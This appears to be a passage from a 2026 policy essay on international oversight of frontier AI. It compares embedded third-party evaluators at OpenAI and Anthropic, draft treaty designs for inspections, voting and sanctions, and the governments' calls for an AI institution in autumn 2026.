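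OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four partners. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave.

| Evaluator | Team and period | Access | Limits on what it may publish |
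|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, data and records | OpenAI may request redactions; employees' remarks need its confirmation or other proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December 2026 | A few models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

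Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. The fourth partner, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers study what happens inside models.

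Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than oversight.

On 5 November, METR published its first results from inside Anthropic, including some unwelcome ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, although it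 based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check most of METR's reasoning and have to take its word for what the evidence meant. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to describe what was missing. Being able to describe the gaps is valuable, because readers would otherwise have thought they had seen the whole case.

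The value of that word is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. The November review shows that METR can contradict Anthropic in public, which weakens the charge of bias, but it does not resolve his other objection, that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

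### Could an international body use them?

Embedded evaluators see unreleased models and their training records, so they could give an international body evidence that the UN's scientific panel lacks. But the present arrangements serve the companies' boards, customers and critics. Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American non-profit chosen by an American company, and American officials would feel the same about evaluators chosen by a Chinese laboratory.

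An international body could accredit evaluators and set standard terms for their work. Transluce already plans to document its working conditions under a common standard, which would make it easier to see which company gave the least access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove developers' specific safety claims. Claims such as "our monitors cover every internal use of this model" would be easier to compare between countries than a general verdict on safety. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

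Redaction is the harder problem. Anthropic withheld evidence that could speed up other developers, and it would be least willing to share that evidence with a foreign government that has AI companies of its own. A body might receive only the conclusions and a statement of how far redactions affected them. That could satisfy allied governments, but probably not a rival that suspects the evaluators. Having two evaluators from rival countries work together in each laboratory would be more convincing, but much harder to arrange. The ban on publishing results about internal models would also have to end, because other governments know least about those models.

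### A network in place of an overseer

In September 2026, more than 30 countries, most of them European, called for stricter controls on frontier AI and for governments to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the controls but doubts the institution. He would first build expertise in many countries and then connect it.

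His model is the internet, which no single organisation runs. One body develops technical standards, regional registries hand out the numbers that identify devices and networks, and another organisation coordinates names and addresses. Security developed in a similar way. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the internet, and the response was disorganised. Emergency teams then formed for particular countries, industries and networks, and in 1990 a forum began to connect them so that they could warn each other about new weaknesses.

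Komaitis sees the AI institutes as the start of such a network. An evaluator in Nairobi may notice a model's fault in a local language that one in California would miss, and a government that relies on foreign assessments cannot make its own decisions about risk. The institutes would need common test standards, safe ways to share sensitive findings, and accreditation to show that they could be trusted with a frontier model. A network also has no single headquarters that a powerful state could capture or defund.

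Komaitis's argument is strongest on expertise, which no treaty can create quickly. It is weaker on access because, as he concedes, AI is far more concentrated than the internet. An emergency team could study the Morris worm on its own computers, but an institute can study an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. A network operator that ignored internet standards would also cut itself off from everyone else, while an AI developer that turns evaluators away loses little except goodwill.

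Gyges's objection to METR therefore applies to the whole network. A company risks little by being open while its models look safe. If evaluators found something that might delay a valuable product, or a government decided that a model was a military secret, the company would have its strongest reason yet to stop giving evaluators access. None of the arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI has faced that kind of pressure. Laws that required access would help, but each would bind only the companies it covers.

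### Where soft means have worked

Peer review and publicity have worked best when outsiders had a selfish reason to act on a body's findings. Banks act because they fear fines for handling dirty money, and Japan acted because it did not want badly supervised aircraft over its cities, both without an order from an international organisation. Fewer outsiders have such a reason in AI. Insurers, large customers and cloud providers could insist on a good audit before signing a contract, but they may be reluctant to lose the leading developers as partners, and a government could tell its own suppliers to ignore a foreign assessment.

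The target must also have something to lose and be small enough for others to do without. Years on the black list have not made North Korea comply, partly because it already had few dealings with foreign banks. The United States is hard to pressure for the opposite reason, since almost nobody can do without it. The countries whose AI developers matter most are much more like the United States than like Thailand.

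Reviews also work better when faults are hard to hide. Visiting reviewers can see that a country has no law against money laundering or employs too few aviation inspectors, and could see just as easily that it has nobody to supervise AI developers. They would be unlikely to notice a secret training run. A government could pass the review by showing them good laws, a well-staffed regulator and every data centre except the one used for the secret run.

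## How do the detailed proposals combine members, votes and inspections?

Finding a secret training run would require inspectors with a right of entry. Researchers have drafted several complete designs for a body that could send them, and the designs differ most over who may order an inspection.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the United States and China in joint charge of a worldwide halt. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They think developers are not on course to keep such a system under control.

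*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same purpose and much of the same wording. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) whose members vote.

Two older designs would regulate frontier AI without halting it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that grows in phases out of existing cooperation. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that certifies states and whose members restrict trade with states that fail certification.

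| | US–China agreement | ISIA | Phased agency | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | All states that join the treaty | Allies in the institutes' network and states at the AI summits | Possibly a small group that expands |
| Treatment of outsiders | No AI chips; members may act against dangerous projects | Members may watch them with satellites and other intelligence | No advanced chips | Limits on trade in AI products and chips |
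| Decision rule | The United States and China must agree | Majority of a 15-seat council | In the early phases, agreement among institutes and at summits | A board of states and outside experts |
| What is inspected, and by whom | Chips, training runs and research, largely by Americans and Chinese | Chips, training runs and research, by the agency's staff | National rules, then data centres on trial, by the agency | National regulation, by the organisation; companies, by their own governments |
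| After a breach | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, in the last resort force | Sanctions, or referral to the UN | Loss of chip imports | Loss of certification and trade |

### Two governments in charge

The US–China agreement has an Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries. Both must agree to every new decision, and either can veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff. Other countries may join, but they get no vote. They can suggest amendments, which the Council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. The Council could admit more members later, and Scher and colleagues let the negotiators decide which countries those would be.

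The agreement bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the limit in Section 1's example. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations as the agreement allows, so new frontier models would be illegal, although people could keep using existing ones. A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side may refuse. Within 120 days, members must also place every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private owners.

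More controversially, the agreement restricts research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, or a hundredfold in a little over four years. A run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations would then produce what takes 10<sup>24</sup> today. Anyone may keep 16 H100s unmonitored, and they can finish the smaller run in about a week. If the estimate is roughly right, limits on chips alone would soon stop being effective.

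Checking the ban would require intrusive surveillance, with American and Chinese officials interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and sitting as auditors inside some organisations. Critics worry that such powers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. This supports some public control over AI, but it does not show that this much surveillance is safe.

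The main objection, which Scher and colleagues concede, is that neither government wants such an agreement. They reply that leaders who understood the danger would change their minds, since even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. They add that the two countries can start with much smaller commitments. In their staged version, Washington and Beijing first issue a joint declaration and fund research on verification. Later they exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs, and only then do they negotiate limits.

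The staged plan is the stronger half of the reply. Two governments could both accept the 10 per cent figure and still race if each expected the other to race anyway. A yearly exchange of reports would at least give each government some practice in checking the other's declarations.

### An agency whose members vote

ISIA spreads control much more widely. Under Article III of the draft treaty, every member has one vote in a conference that meets at least once a year, sets policy and adopts the budget. The conference also elects members to ten of the 15 seats on the Executive Council. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have no veto on the Executive Council.

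When the agency's staff propose a change to a technical limit, such as the largest permitted training run, the Council has 24 hours to look for consensus. After that, a majority of the members present and voting decides. In an emergency the Director-General can change a limit alone, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The US–China agreement adopts the 30-day rule but not the vote.

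A challenge inspection also needs a majority of the Council, which is eight members, so eight countries could send inspectors into the United States or China even if both objected. The five permanent members could not block an inspection that the other ten supported.

However, the Council cannot act unless two-thirds of its members attend, so any six can block a decision by staying away. China would need five allies to do this, which is far harder than casting a veto but not impossible. A rule allowing a second meeting to go ahead with whoever attends could prevent such a boycott.

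The two drafts also differ in who carries out inspections. *Article IX* of the ISIA treaty has the agency's own staff interview researchers and work as auditors inside high-risk organisations, whereas the US–China agreement would use Americans and Chinese. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an Australian commentary, gives a reason to prefer outsiders, since a country with frontier laboratories might go easy on its own or use an inspection to spy on a rival's. It recommends that Australia, which has no frontier models, help to build the verification methods, but admits that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

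The missile treaties, by contrast, support using national inspectors, since Washington and Moscow believed what their own officers saw. An AI body could use both its own inspectors and national ones. Scher and colleagues would partly do this by requiring the technical body to give all its information, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so that each can draw its own conclusions.

The obvious objection to ISIA is that no great power will let other countries vote to send inspectors into its data centres. In response, the treaty's annotations cite precedents, chiefly the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose 193 members have accepted inspections. They include the United States and China, neither of which has a veto. But much less is at stake in a chemical plant than in computers on which an army and an economy may depend, and no member of that organisation has ever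 tested the rule by requesting a challenge inspection.

Scher and colleagues, writing later in 2025, evidently did not think precedent was enough. They proposed a veto for the two leading powers, arguing that powerful states will join only an agreement that serves their security.

### An agency that grows in phases

Belfield proposes a plan in phases, so that governments aren't asked for everything at once. In the first phase, national AI institutes test frontier models. They then strengthen their network, and governments use the AI summits to agree on safeguards. After that, an international agency monitors whether countries apply the safeguards, and in the fifth phase it tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

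National rules would tighten at the same time. A company that now tells its government about a large training run might later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for permission. The agency would mostly check these national systems, so it would need far fewer inspectors than if it supervised every developer itself.

A separate Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on countries to take part by letting them import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. Belfield thinks this could work better than the nuclear equivalent because fewer companies are involved. Each item that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

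The plan assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms removed that need, or if training could be spread over many small sites.

Its bigger weakness is speed. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or even decades, but argues that each step is modest, that the first ones have already happened, and that every new rule creates pressure to close the loopholes around it. Events since 2024 support this only in part. The institutes have formed their network and run joint tests, but in January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the American reporting order that Belfield's first phase relied on, and the network still has no safeguards to monitor. Meanwhile, AI has improved much faster than the institutions have.

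China might also object because the agency would grow out of cooperation among American allies, and its power over other countries would build on export controls that already restrict China's access to chips. Belfield pairs the agency with a US-led project to train frontier models, and leaves agreements with adversaries until that project's final phase.

### Certifying states instead of companies

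Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would set minimum standards and check whether each state has the laws and regulators to enforce them, much as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. National regulators would deal with the companies, so the organisation would never have to enter a data centre and a leading state's commercial secrets would be protected from foreign inspectors. A state with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

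Members would enforce the standards by banning imports of any goods whose supply chain used AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting chips to those states.

Sanctions often fail because each country would like the others to bear the cost. To address this, Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification. Suppose ten certified states each earn $2 billion a year from AI trade with an offender and $30 billion from AI trade with one another. With optional enforcement, a state could keep trading with the offender without risking the $30 billion. Under the proposal, that state could lose its own certification and, with it, the $30 billion. States would therefore have to coordinate to avoid punishing the offender, whereas they normally have to coordinate to punish it.

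The main objection to the proposal is that it covers only civilian AI. It exempts whatever a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues reply that private companies lead the field, that military arms control will be slow, and that civilian rules can serve as a trial for military ones. Companies still produce nearly all notable models, so starting with civilian AI makes sense. But a certified state could run a secret military project, the kind its rivals would fear most, without breaking any rule.

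### A refused inspection under two designs

Suppose an engineer reports that country M has a hidden data centre with 2,000 H100s. If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the site can reach the US–China agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about two weeks. Another member asks to inspect the site, and M refuses.

Under the US–China agreement, the member can ask M for an explanation, which M must give within five days, or go straight to the Executive Council to request a challenge inspection. The United States and China decide on the request, and either can block it, while M has no vote. If they approve the inspection, M must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from other members may watch the building and search anyone who leaves. Each inspector needs M's approval, so M could delay the inspection by rejecting names unless the members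 had settled the lists beforehand.

If the complainant waits five days for an explanation and M then uses its full 24 hours, the chips will have done about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, two-fifths of the limit, even if the Council decides instantly.

Once M has refused, the Council can demand extra monitoring, order M to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from computer sabotage to air strikes. Washington and Beijing must again agree to any of these measures. If they do not, any member may take Protective Actions alone, provided it has credible evidence of a forbidden project and has tried gentler measures where time allowed. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

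Refusing a challenge inspection would not be enough to justify force, because the article on challenge inspections is not among those whose violation permits Protective Actions. The complainant would have to rely on the engineer's evidence of undeclared chips, since failing to declare chips breaches a listed article. This limit is sensible, because a government might refuse inspectors to protect an unrelated military secret. It also leaves the state considering an attack to judge whether its own evidence is good enough.

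Now suppose that M, the suspected country, is China. China can veto both the inspection and any finding against itself, because the agreement makes no exception for a Council member under suspicion. The chemical weapons council lets neither the accuser nor the accused vote. The United States would still have its own intelligence and its inspectors at China's declared sites, and those inspectors could retaliate by refusing to approve China's smaller training runs. Its other options would be to leave the agreement, which takes 12 months' notice, or to attack China, a nuclear power. The agreement is therefore much better at controlling third countries than at settling a dispute between its two leading members.

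Under Trager and colleagues' design, M's own regulator would send the first official to the site. If the company turned that official away, M's courts and police would deal with it, and the international organisation would get involved only if they did nothing. The situation would become serious if M's government protected the site and refused to let the organisation check how M's regulator had handled the matter.

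The organisation would then decide whether M keeps its certificate. Trager and colleagues want its board to include technical experts and members from civil society and from states with and without frontier developers. A single member friendly to M might be able to block the certificate's withdrawal if the board required consensus, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it puts countries on its lists, whereas M would need many supporters under majority voting.

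A state that lost its certificate could no longer trade AI products or chips with any member that enforced the rules. Nobody would force open the data centre, and its 2,000 chips would keep working until they wore out. The loss of new chips would hurt M badly over a few years, but the training run in this example takes two weeks and could finish well before then.

Trade limits would also do little against the United States, the largest supplier of AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, so members that stopped trading with the United States would probably suffer more than it would. Neither design has a good way to make the strongest AI powers admit inspectors they want to keep out.

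### The official calls of autumn 2026

Governments have begun to ask for something similar, though in much vaguer terms. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland led a joint appeal. The full text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" once a model's abilities pass certain thresholds.

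The call commits nobody to much. Governments would only "explore" the institution, which could "enable" verification merely by publishing methods for others to use. The call does not specify who would belong, how they would vote or what would follow a breach. Its most original proposal is to convene states when a model crosses a threshold. That needs only a soft mandate, but somebody would still have to know that a model had crossed the threshold.

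Finland's list of 21 September has leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. They also include Kazakhstan and Kenya, which had also signed the agreement to create WAICO, so some governments supported China's organisation and still asked for another one. The call stayed open for signature, and the number of countries later passed 30.

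The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were all missing from the call at first (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*), but their absence did not always mean opposition. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, and Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration in November.

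On 23 September the UN Security Council met to discuss AI and international security, and Sam Altman of OpenAI briefed its members. The Security Council could order every state to admit inspectors, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, as they could on the Executive Council proposed by Scher and colleagues.

Two months later, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

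The next day the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that cooperation should include common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted AI companies held to account, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are. He saw the UN's existing dialogue and scientific panel as the way to build this cooperation, but neither has the power to inspect.

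Much of the summit's effort went instead to expanding AI capacity in poorer countries. The summit closed with an appeal for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in that capacity, and participants proposed regional pools of chips that several countries could share.

A year is very little time. In 2023, Trager and colleagues recommended that states agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a summit, and the organisation still does not exist. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the date.

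### How Washington and Beijing responded

The American government has so far preferred to deal with its companies directly. In September Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Earlier that year the United States had voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel, which it considered an overreach, and an institution that could set standards and enable verification would go much further than the panel.

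China's position has been less clear. China did not sign the September call, and in November it ratified the agreement to create WAICO, which has no inspectors. Xinhua, its state news agency, reported Guterres's appeal in Barbados fully and without criticism, but included no comment from the Chinese government. China voted for the UN panel in February and might accept a UN framework that asked for reports and training. It might not let foreigners into its data centres, though, and the autumn's appeals did not require either government to say whether it would.
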